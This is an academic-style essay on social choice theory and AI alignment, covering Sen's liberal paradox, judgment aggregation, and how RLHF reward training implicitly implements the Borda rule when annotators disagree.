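Each minister decides whether their own department uses the tool, and the government's preference must follow that decision. The Interior minister prefers "nobody" to "Interior only", and the Health minister prefers "Health only" to "nobody", so the government must have both preferences. Both ministers prefer "Interior only" to "Health only", so by the Pareto condition the government must too. The government then prefers "Health only" to "nobody", "nobody" to "Interior only", and "Interior only" to "Health only", which is a cycle.

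No ranking respects both remits and the shared preference, so an AI cannot find one. It could instead use the Borda rule, which gives three points to "Interior only", two to "nobody" and one to "Health only". But choosing "Interior only" would make the Interior minister use a tool that she has decided her department should not use.

The conflict might seem to arise because there is only one licence. If Interior takes it, Health cannot, so the two remits overlap from the start. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) observes that Sen's book example has the same feature, unlike the case of two people each painting their own bathroom. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, call the book example a classical allocation problem, in which a planner must assign one indivisible item to someone.

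The paradox remains even with a second copy. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) give Lewd and Prude a copy each, and the same problem can arise in a government with two licences. The Health minister wants his department to use the tool, and wants Interior to use it too if Health does. The Interior minister wants neither department to use it, but if Health does, she wants Interior to have it as well so that she can see what Health is finding. If each minister decides for their own department, Health uses the tool and Interior does not. This contradicts the judgment, which both ministers accept, that if Health uses it, Interior should too.

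In practice the Interior minister could avoid this contradiction by waiting to see what Health does. Once Health had gone ahead, she would choose to use the tool, and nobody would have overruled her. A right to decide may therefore differ from the decisiveness in Sen's theorem. Several of his critics developed this possibility.

### Weakening unanimity or weakening the remits

Sen's own answer keeps the rights and restricts the Pareto condition. In 1976 he distinguished what people prefer from what they want the group to count. In Suzumura's reconstruction, the group first combines what each member prefers within his or her own sphere into one ranking. A *liberal* is a member who asks the group to count only those of his or her preferences that agree with such a ranking. Sen proved that one liberal member is enough to remove the conflict, as long as the rights do not conflict with each other.

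In the example, the two remits combine to rank "Health only" first, "nobody" second and "Interior only" last. If the Interior minister is a liberal, she asks the government to count only her preference for "nobody" over "Interior only", even though she still thinks the tool would be safer with her than with Health. The government then no longer has a unanimous preference to respect, so Health gets the tool.

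Both ministers think this outcome is worse than letting Interior have it, so Sen needs a reason to ignore their agreement. In the book example, the reason is that the two people agree because each wants to manage what the other reads. Economists call such preferences *meddlesome*. This reason is weaker for a cabinet, because the Interior minister's concern about data security isn't meddlesome, and ministers meet partly to raise concerns about one another's plans.

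Suzumura also describes a "passive" liberal, who wants to respect other people's spheres but doesn't know which preferences to set aside, and leaves that decision to a well-informed umpire. An AI could act as the umpire for a minister who asked it to. If it discounted her preferences without being asked, it would be overruling her.

The proviso about conflicting rights matters too. Suppose the ministers for Interior and Health each choose their own department's software supplier. The Interior minister wants the same supplier as Health, while the Health minister wants a different one from Interior. Whatever the combination, one of them would want to switch. If each minister is decisive over their own department's supplier, the group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even without the unanimity condition. The philosopher Allan Gibbard avoided this by letting people insist on a feature of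 their own sphere only if they prefer it unconditionally. Each minister's preference depends on the other's choice, so neither could insist on a supplier.

To resolve Sen's original conflict, Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* calls such rights *alienable*. Roughly, a person's right to have A rather than B lapses if insisting on it would let other people's rights and unanimous preferences lead to something that the person likes no better than B. The Interior minister has a right to "nobody" over "Interior only". If she insists on it, Health will use its own right to replace "nobody" with "Health only", which she likes least, so she waives her right. The Health minister has no reason to waive his, since only "Interior only", his favourite, can displace "Health only". Interior therefore gets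 the tool, which both ministers prefer to Health getting it.

This result is attractive, but Gibbard's rule infers the waiver from her preferences, so she might never have agreed to it. She might refuse on principle to put her department's name to the tool, even if her refusal means that Health will use it. The law might also make her personally responsible for her department's data, and a minister cannot waive a legal duty just because she would prefer the outcome. An AI could tell her what she would lose by insisting on her right, but it should not treat the right as waived until she has explicitly waived it and has the authority to do so.

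### Rights to act

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and that any collective choice is limited to the options that remain. He rejected the idea that a right fixes part of a collective ranking. The Interior minister rules out "Interior only" by declining the tool, and the Health minister rules out "nobody" by taking it, which leaves "Health only". The cycle disappears because the government doesn't have to rank the options that the ministers have ruled out.

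Health ends up with the tool, as under Sen's proposal, and again both ministers would have preferred Interior to have it. They could agree that Health will give up its claim and Interior will use the tool. But once Health had done so, the Interior minister would prefer to leave the tool unused, so they would need a way to hold her to the agreement, such as a binding cabinet decision.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, developed a more general account in terms of *game forms*. A game form specifies who may do what, and what outcome follows from each combination of actions, without mentioning anyone's preferences. A right is then a set of permitted actions, together with limits on how others may respond. Pattanaik and Xu retell the example that Gaertner and his co-authors used against Sen. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and have these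 preferences:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Both white | Both blue | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white |
| Person 2 | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white | Both white | Both blue |

The two people dress at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. If each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, both wear white. But person 2 would rather have worn blue while person 1 wore white, and that outcome differs from "both white" only in the colour of person 2's own shirt. If person 2 is decisive over that pair, the group must not choose "both white" under Sen's condition. Yet both people chose freely, and it would be odd to say that anyone had violated their rights.

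The example also shows that an AI could know the preference profile perfectly and still be unable to work out from it alone what a group that respects these rights will do. If both people are bold and pick the shirt that could give them their best result, person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue. This outcome differs from the earlier one, although their preferences are the same.

Something similar happens with the tool. Suppose someone offers the licence to each minister in turn, and each answer is final. If the Interior minister answers first, she knows that Health will take the tool if she refuses it, and she prefers "Interior only" to "Health only", so she takes it. If the Health minister answers first, he knows that if he refuses, Interior will refuse too and the tool will go unused, so he takes it. In either order, each minister can refuse the tool, or take it if it is still available.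 But the first order ends with "Interior only" and the second with "Health only", which both ministers like less.

The game-form account explains what a right is without removing the conflict with unanimity. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) worked out the conditions under which the conflict returns, for several theories of how people play such games. Sen objected that accounts of this kind are too rigid because they don't allow one violation of rights to be traded off against another. *Rights: Why do they matter, and to whom?* replies that ruling out such trade-offs makes sense if rights matter because people would agree to them as terms for living together.

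Pattanaik and Xu also argue that permitted actions don't capture the whole of a right. An employer may dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim, though the physical act is the same. They also imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A woman stays at home, and her husband would have punished her if she had gone out. They doubt that he has violated her right if she would have stayed in anyway, but he has if she stayed in for fear of him. An AI that learns from ministers' choices faces the same ambiguity. If the health minister turns down a tool after the finance minister has hinted at budget cuts, his refusal is poor evidence of what he wants for his department.

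### Departments as experts

Remits often cover judgments as well as actions. A cabinet may rely on its health department to say how fast a disease is spreading and on its finance department to say what a lockdown would cost. Dietrich and List show that Sen's conflict also arises for judgments. In their example, half of a committee's members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming.

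| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | Yes | No | No |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | No | Yes | No |

Each member's judgments are consistent. If the committee follows its experts, it accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that emissions at that level will cause warming. But every member denies that there will be warming, so a committee that respects both its experts and its unanimous judgments contradicts itself.

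Dietrich and List's theorem applies when any two questions on a list are linked, so that some answer to one, together with answers to other questions on the list, can rule out an answer to the other. If the members may hold any consistent views, no rule can give two members the final say on one question each, accept everything the members all agree on, and always give consistent answers. The same holds for two separate subgroups, such as departments or subcommittees, even if each has the final say only when its own members are unanimous. They derive Sen's theorem as a special case by treating "A is preferable to B" as a proposition that a group can accept or reject.

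They also describe conditions that prevent the conflict. It doesn't arise if at least one member defers to the others on questions in their remits. Suppose the Interior minister adopts the Health minister's view that Health should use the tool rather than leave it idle, but keeps her own view about Interior. To be consistent, she must then rank "Health only" first and "Interior only" last, so she no longer agrees with him that Interior should have it. A member can also prevent the conflict by taking no position on matters in others' remits, or on anything that would commit her to one. The paradox also disappears if the remits have no logical connection, as when people live on separate islands, but Dietrich and List think such cases are rare.

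The choice between respecting members' remits and respecting unanimity depends partly on the kind of right. For a personal liberty, Dietrich and List treat the choice as a question about values, but for expertise on matters of fact, it also matters which method is more likely to reach the truth. The climate committee has good reason to follow its experts. All its members deny that there will be warming, but each half also rejects a premise that the other half knows more about, so their agreement may be weak evidence. This argument fails if the supposed experts know no more about their own subject than anyone else.

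### Whose preferences count on which question

An AI that knew both ministers' rankings exactly would still not know who should have the tool. It would give the tool to Health if it followed Sen or Nozick, and to Interior if it followed Gibbard. On the game-form account, the outcome depends on which minister answers first. The AI therefore has to learn which preferences count on which questions, whether a minister can waive a remit, and in what order ministers decide.

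Laws set out the powers of departments, and many cabinets have written rules about which decisions a minister may take alone. An AI can read these documents, but they may not cover a case in which two ministers would both prefer to set a remit aside.

The AI can also ask the ministers both which option they prefer and whether they want that preference to count. The Interior minister might say that the tool would be better placed in her department, but that she does not want her opinion to count, because Health should decide about its own use of the tool. Her colleague might give the same ranking and insist that the whole cabinet should settle the matter. Sen (1996), in *Rights: Formulation and Consequences*, wrote that thinking about the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". In this case, both ministers can rank Interior above Health without both wanting the government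 to act on that ranking.

A single person can have preferences that they don't want to count, too. Someone who is trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette but not want an AI to consider that when it orders the shopping. An AI that serves one person therefore has to learn more than what that person wants, but the person has the authority to say which wishes to set aside. If the two ministers disagree about which of them should decide about the tool, neither can settle the question for both. The AI would have to look to the prime minister, or to the law that gave the departments their powers.

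## What do current training methods learn when members disagree?

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments rarely choose an aggregation rule. They pool many people's judgments and fit a single function to them. If those people disagree, the fitting procedure determines how their judgments are combined, so it works as an aggregation rule anyway. An AI that learned the ministers' values this way would have a voting rule built into it, which under idealised conditions is the Borda rule.

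### From comparisons to scores

The fitting procedure is part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the standard approach to aligning the most advanced AI models. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a function that gives every output one score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

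The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the comparisons. If *r*(*y*) is the score of output *y*, the predicted probability that a person prefers *y* to *z* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

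The formula suits a single set of preferences that people report with some noise. If 60 answers out of 100 favour A over B, the reward model scores A slightly higher and treats the other 40 answers as errors. It would give the same scores if 60 people were certain that A is better and 40 were certain that B is.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on this problem, explain what the scores amount to. They assume unlimited comparisons, so that the procedure has the true proportion *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) of people who prefer *y* to *z* for every pair. They also let the reward model give each option any score at all, and suppose that the options to compare come up at random from a fixed distribution. The Borda score of *y* is then the average of *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) over a randomly drawn *z*, or how often *y* wins. (A draw of *y* against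 itself counts as half a win. The examples below leave these draws out unless they say otherwise, which doesn't change the order when all options are equally likely to come up.)

Training minimises the average, over random pairs, of

−*P*(*y* ≻ *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is zero. That derivative is proportional to the average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* ≻ *z*), which gives the identity

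Borda(*y*) = the average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The left side is how often people choose *y*, and the right side is how often the fitted scores predict they will. The right side averages over the same list of scores *r*(*z*) for every option, and σ is an increasing function, so an option with a higher score has a higher average. It therefore also has a higher Borda score, so the reward model ranks the options exactly as the Borda rule does.

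Ernst Zermelo published this identity in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning methods that combine preferences, An and Du (2026) also describe Borda as the most notable voting rule that preference training applies implicitly.

### Three committees

The earlier split, in which majority voting picks A and the Borda rule picks B, also occurs in a committee of five where three members rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. These shares are the Borda scores, so the reward model ranks B first. With C's fitted score set to zero, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55.

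| Comparison | Members who prefer the first option | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Although the reward model gets every option's average right, its prediction for every pair of options is wrong. Between A and B, it predicts that most people will choose B, when most choose A. More data would not help, because these predictions already assume perfect knowledge of the members' preferences.

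B may still be a good choice for this committee, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable options, and note the standard complaint that it therefore favours bland ones. They also report that, before training, many developers replace the divided answers to each comparison with the majority's answer. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first. Replacing the answers may look like data cleaning, but it can change which option the committee appears to prefer.

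In the three ministers' cycle, every option has a Borda score of 0.5, so the reward model scores all three equally. It would do the same if the ministers had no preference between the options. Equal scores also leave the language model's behaviour unchanged, so a model that already tended to recommend health will keep doing so because of its earlier training, not because of the ministers' preferences.

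The tie depends on asking about each pair equally often. If the AI asks ministers to compare tax cuts with health, and tax cuts with defence, twice as often as health with defence, the ranking becomes defence, tax cuts, health. Defence gains because ministers compare it more often with tax cuts, which it beats. No minister has changed an answer, so the target fails the test that it should not depend on how the AI asks the questions.

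Suppose someone adds a fourth option, defence with the money paid a year late, and every minister ranks it just below defence. Each minister gives each option one point for every option they rank below it.

| | Minister 1 | Minister 2 | Minister 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Health | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Tax cuts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Delayed defence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

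Defence now wins. All three ministers would reject the new option in favour of the old one, yet its presence breaks the tie.

### Copies and shared weights

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding an option almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores that standard reward training learns. Language models are prone to this problem because they produce many variants of the same answer. The researchers also tested the effect with the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance received the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies to the data, after which descriptions about art scored highest. The experiment used simulated readers and a single request, so it shows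 that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

Their remedy gives less weight to options that resemble others. An option's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. When a near-copy is added, the two options split the original's weight. In the Paris experiment, the weighted scores stayed roughly the same after the near-copies were added. Someone still has to decide how to measure closeness between answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure.

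The guarantee also assumes that people feel almost the same about near-copies. If the ministers were indifferent between prompt and delayed defence, adding the copy would help health instead, because health beats both versions. Giving each version half of defence's original weight would then restore the three-way tie. But the ministers all prefer prompt defence, so with the same weights, and counting an option drawn against itself as half a win, health and tax cuts return to 0.5 while prompt defence scores 0.58 and delayed defence 0.42. Weighting therefore removes only part of the distortion, since prompt defence still gains from beating delayed defence.

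Real reward models also can't score every output independently, because they calculate all scores from features of the outputs using the same weights. Imagine a crude reward model that scores spending proposals only by cost. Every minister ranks a hospital first, a clinic second, a cheap desk third and an expensive desk last. The hospital costs the most, followed by the clinic, the expensive desk and the cheap desk. The best fit gives higher scores to higher costs, because that is right for every comparison except the one between the desks. The reward model therefore scores the expensive desk above the cheap one, even though every minister ranks them the other way round.

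This violates the Pareto condition, which the Borda rule satisfies. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others showing that a wide family of training procedures, including the standard one, has this problem. For each procedure in the family, there are features and a population for which a reward model that adds up weighted features reverses a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to more complex reward models. These results show that a real system can fail to match the Borda rule even on the easiest kind of question, one on which all members agree. They do not show how often this happens.

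### What pooled comparisons leave out

Suppose the AI should choose the option with the highest average utility, and assume that the ministers' utilities are comparable. One minister prefers health to defence by 4 units, and the other two prefer defence by 1.05 units each. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first chooses health 98 per cent of the time and the others each choose it 26 per cent of the time. The pooled answers split evenly, as they would if all three ministers were indifferent, although total utility favours health by 1.9 units.

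Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility can be lost in this way. They define an alignment method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. When β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

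If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

once there are enough options. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so a method may deliver only 40 per cent of the achievable average utility even with unlimited data. The worst case is a small minority who care intensely about one option while everyone else mildly prefers all the others. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that every comparison splits evenly, which leaves no trace of the option that matters.

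For reward training without the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, they prove that the distortion is at most *D*², or about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially as β rises. If developers also pair the outputs in certain correlated ways, it has no upper limit in terms of β. The same results apply to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model.

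In the exponential case, most comparisons set *a* or *b* against a popular option *c*. The majority likes *c* best, likes *a* a little and gets nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*. Because the minority nearly always chooses *b* over *c*, *b* can win slightly more of these comparisons than *a* does, and the reward model then scores it higher. This does harm only if the language model can't simply recommend *c*. If it hardly ever produced *c* before, the penalty keeps *c* rare, and training pushes the model towards *b* even though *a* would have given people far more on average. The example needs comparison data very unlike what the language model normally produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

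A committee is easier to learn from than an anonymous crowd because the AI knows which minister gave each answer and can ask each of them to make the same comparison many times. If ministers answered as the formula assumes, the AI could infer how strongly they felt from how inconsistent their answers were. However, a careless minister would look like one with weak preferences, and a minister who always gave the same answer would reveal only a ranking. Treating everyone's inconsistency as the same measure of strength is another way of comparing utilities between people, and that comparison needs a justification.

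### Training on the comparisons directly

*Nash learning from human feedback* aims for a way of answering that does at least as well as any alternative when people compare the two, without reducing the comparisons to scores. In theory, this is the solution to a game in which two players each choose a probability for every option, and the payoff is the margin by which people prefer one player's draw to the other's. In practice, developers approach the solution by training a language model against versions of itself.

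For a fixed set of options, the solution is a *maximal lottery*. The committee that ranked A, B and C gets A with certainty, because A beats both B and C. For the three ministers, the lottery gives health, defence and tax cuts a one-third chance each. Adding delayed defence doesn't change these chances, because it gets no chance itself. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding an option that is approximately the same as another can change the lottery, however close the two are.

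Under the same assumptions about how people answer, Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds *D*, the lowest limit any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The same limit holds with the penalty if they compare the result only with others that stay equally close to the original language model. Nash learning's advantage over reward training is therefore largest where the penalty most increases reward training's distortion.

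A lottery may not answer the ministers' question. They asked for a ranking, and an AI trained this way would recommend health on some days and tax cuts on others. The one-third chances also don't mean the money should be split three ways, a separate proposal that the ministers might all dislike. The lottery does show that the ministers disagree, which three equal scores conceal. Halpern and colleagues also describe training several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split. Using one model per minister would reproduce every two-to-one vote in the cycle, but someone would still have to decide how to use the three models when the committee needs a single plan.

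### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large losses for some people. Wojtowicz and colleagues (August 2026) examine how an AI's choices affect each person separately. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, such as a patient's age in a decision about kidneys. They summarise an AI system by its *impact*, a list of how much its choices shift each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's gain or loss is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

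The researchers applied this to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, dilemmas for self-driving cars and responses from language models. The last set came from 2,387 people. Pooled RLHF left some of them worse off than a random choice between the two responses would have, as did maximising total utility and giving each person an equal chance of deciding. Adding a constraint guaranteed everyone a minimum utility, but raising that minimum lowered the average further. A few people whose preferences clashed with most others' accounted for that drop.

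In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things to different degrees, while in the driving and language model data they often wanted opposite things. The researchers calculated the gains and losses from preferences they had estimated from people's choices, so the results are not direct evidence of how anyone fared. The results also depend on the assumption about weighted features. The researchers reduced each language model response to 15 features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough.

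One of their theoretical results seems to conflict with the Borda result. If people and the trained system face the same mix of questions, pooled RLHF has the same average impact as drawing a person at random for each question and following that person's answer. This result assumes that the system chooses with the probabilities its scores imply. In the committee of five, drawing a member at random would choose A in 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent of those with C. The fitted scores give 42 and 78 per cent, which also average 60. But if developers push the system to always pick the highest-scoring option, B always wins. So the same scores can act like a lottery among members or like a Borda election, depending on how hard the developers optimise.

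### Is universal alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) drew a stronger conclusion from Arrow's and Sen's theorems, that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone through a democratic process. Arrow proved that no voting rule meets all his conditions, but Mishra reads him as showing that there is no unique voting rule for the purpose. That would suggest that several rules meet the conditions and that the difficulty is choosing among them.

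Arrow's theorem does not stop RLHF from producing an answer either. In Mishra's own example, three blocs of 30, 45 and 25 per cent have rankings that form the same cycle as the ministers'. Standard reward training, in the idealised case, gives their favourites Borda scores of 0.425, 0.6 and 0.475, so the largest bloc's favourite wins. The procedure reaches this answer by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives, and whether that is acceptable is debatable.

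Mishra's use of Sen's theorem depends on an example that does not work as printed. Two people, A and B, give feedback on three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this violates the Pareto condition. But those two judgments give the ranking 2, 3, 1, which satisfies the Pareto condition because it respects the only preference A and B share, 3 over 1.

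Giving B the ranking 1, 2, 3 restores the paradox. If A decides between 1 and 3, and B decides between 2 and 3, the group must rank 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, even though both people prefer 1 to 2. The story must then change too, because Mishra describes B as strongly opposed to calling the party fascist, and this ranking makes that B's first choice.

Even the repaired example doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that every AI system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem shows only that a conflict arises for *some* combination of preferences. Ordinary reward training gives nobody the final say over any pair of outputs, so it doesn't satisfy Sen's liberal condition. A system could also give different answers to different users, and Mishra himself recommends building systems for particular groups. His other recommendation, that developers publish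 their voting rule, is better supported, and the Borda result strengthens it because developers may be using a rule without knowing it.

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Fengxiang He's research group, reaches a similar conclusion without either theorem. In its model, each group finds each action either acceptable or unacceptable, and an AI system is universally aligned if it takes only actions that all groups accept. The paper argues that universal alignment is impossible if each group's views are consistent, two groups disagree about some action, and the system must do something useful.

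Those assumptions are too weak as stated. Two of the three ministers may disagree about closing a hospital while all three accept closing an empty barracks, and an AI that recommends closing the barracks satisfies everyone. The argument also needs the assumption that no useful action is acceptable to all. The conclusion is then true, but it follows almost immediately from the definition.

Habib and colleagues also argue that a fair compromise can fail everyone. Suppose each of *N* groups gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other group's favourite a value of ε, and the system chooses each favourite equally often. Each group then gets an average of ε + (1 − ε)/*N*. With three ministers and ε = 0.2, that is 0.47, which isn't enough if each minister requires 0.5. The arithmetic is correct and applies directly to the one-third lottery for the ministers' cycle. But the argument assumes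 that no compromise is worth 0.5 or more to everyone, and that fairness requires choosing the favourites equally often. If the system always chose one minister's favourite, that minister would be fully satisfied.

Mishra relied on theorems about rules that must handle every possible profile of preferences, while Habib and colleagues ask whether any option satisfies everyone at one particular profile. Their question is more useful for an AI that already has a committee to learn from, but it sets a strict standard, since committees regularly act on decisions that some members voted against. Even if no option pleases every member, an AI can still learn what the committee's adopted rule implies. The lack of such an option therefore doesn't show that value learning is the wrong approach altogether, as Habib and colleagues suggest it does.

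They also recommend asking people which options they could accept and which they would veto, rather than only which of two they prefer. This could break the three ministers' tie, though not if each could accept only their top two items, because every item would then have two supporters. But if minister 3, who ranks defence last, said he could accept it, defence would be the only item all three accept, and neither the rankings nor the scores would have shown this.

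## Can a committee or legislature have values of its own?

Every method so far derives the committee's view from its members' views. An AI might instead treat the committee as having its own views and learn those, much as it would learn a person's. Philosophers who defend the idea that a group can have its own views often begin with a puzzle about courts.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q).

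| | P: there was a valid contract | Q: the defendant breached it | P and Q: the defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But a majority accepts that there was a contract, a majority accepts that the defendant breached it, and a majority denies that the defendant is liable. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. It arises because only judge 3 belongs to both of the first two majorities.

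The same problem arises outside courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each claim has two supporters.

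### Why another voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. They looked for a rule that always produces collective judgments with three properties. The judgments must be *complete*, so that the group accepts either each proposition on its list or that proposition's negation. They must be *consistent*, so that it never accepts both. And they must be *deductively closed*, so that the group accepts any proposition on the list that follows from others it accepts. The rule must also meet three conditions:

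- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments have the three properties.
- *Anonymity.* If members swap their sets of judgments, the result stays the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

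No rule can do all this if the group has at least two members and the list includes P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q".

The example of the three judges shows why. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which entails P, which it has rejected. The same problem arises in groups of any other size. In a group of five, for example, two members might accept both P and Q, one only P, one only Q, and one neither, so that each of the three propositions has three supporters.

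Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. Like independence in Arrow's theorem, it prevents the group from considering members' views on one question when settling another. It also prevents the group from treating premises differently from conclusions, though many courts and committees would naturally do so.

A group can also avoid the problem if its members' views have what List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls *unidimensional alignment*. This means the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are as coherent as that person's. This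 resembles Black's result about single-peaked preferences, except that the line orders people instead of options. The three judges can't form such a line because each is alone on one proposition (judge 1 on the breach, judge 2 on whether there was a contract and judge 3 on liability) and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

Each of the remaining remedies has a drawback. The judges could let the presiding judge decide whenever their votes conflict, which gives up anonymity. They could instead accept only what all three accept, which is always consistent but gives up completeness. In this case they agree on none of the questions, so the court would decide nothing and leave the parties without a verdict.

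### Premises first or conclusions first

In practice, the choice is often between two procedures. Under a *premise-based* procedure, the judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, and it follows from those votes that the defendant is liable. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, they vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable.

The premise-based procedure is more useful for learning from the court's decisions because it produces reasons along with a verdict. An AI that knew the court had found the contract valid could apply that finding to later disputes over similar paperwork. If it knew only that two judges had voted against liability, it could not tell whether the court thought the contract was invalid or that the defendant had kept to it.

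But the premise-based procedure can override a unanimous conclusion. It would make the employees buy the guard, although none of them wants to. It also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict, he can falsely deny that there was a contract. The court then finds by two votes to one that there was no contract, and the defendant is found not liable, which is the verdict judge 1 thinks right.

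The procedure also requires someone to choose which propositions are the premises. A court can take them from legal doctrine, but many committees have no such guide. Suppose the judges voted on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant is liable, then derived the answer about breach. They would conclude that there was a contract, that the defendant isn't liable, and therefore that there was no breach. If they voted on breach and liability instead, they would conclude that there was no contract. Like the original result, each of these overrides exactly one majority and matches one judge's judgments. The ministers' cycle had the same structure, with three rankings that each contradicted one majority and belonged to one minister. If "the court's judgments" means the coherent set that overrides the fewest majorities, the target again fails the uniqueness test.

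### A body with its own attitudes

A group that meets regularly can't avoid these conflicts by taking one question at a time. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides in January to cut taxes, decides in June to increase defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has ruled out borrowing and has enough money for either the tax cut or the defence increase, but can afford both only if it cuts something else. Its three leaders might hold these views:

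| | Cut taxes | Increase defence spending | Cut other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Leader 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the party follows the majority every time, it has a programme it can't carry out. If it keeps its first two promises, it must adopt cuts that two of its three leaders oppose. It could instead break one of the promises. To remain coherent, the party must sometimes take a position that most of its leaders reject.

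List and Pettit think that a group must manage such conflicts to pursue purposes over time. In their later theory of group agency, a body that does this can be an agent with attitudes of its own. On List's later account, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Firms, courts and states can qualify if they are suitably organised. List thinks that such group agents really exist, because social scientists describe these bodies as agents with goals and could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

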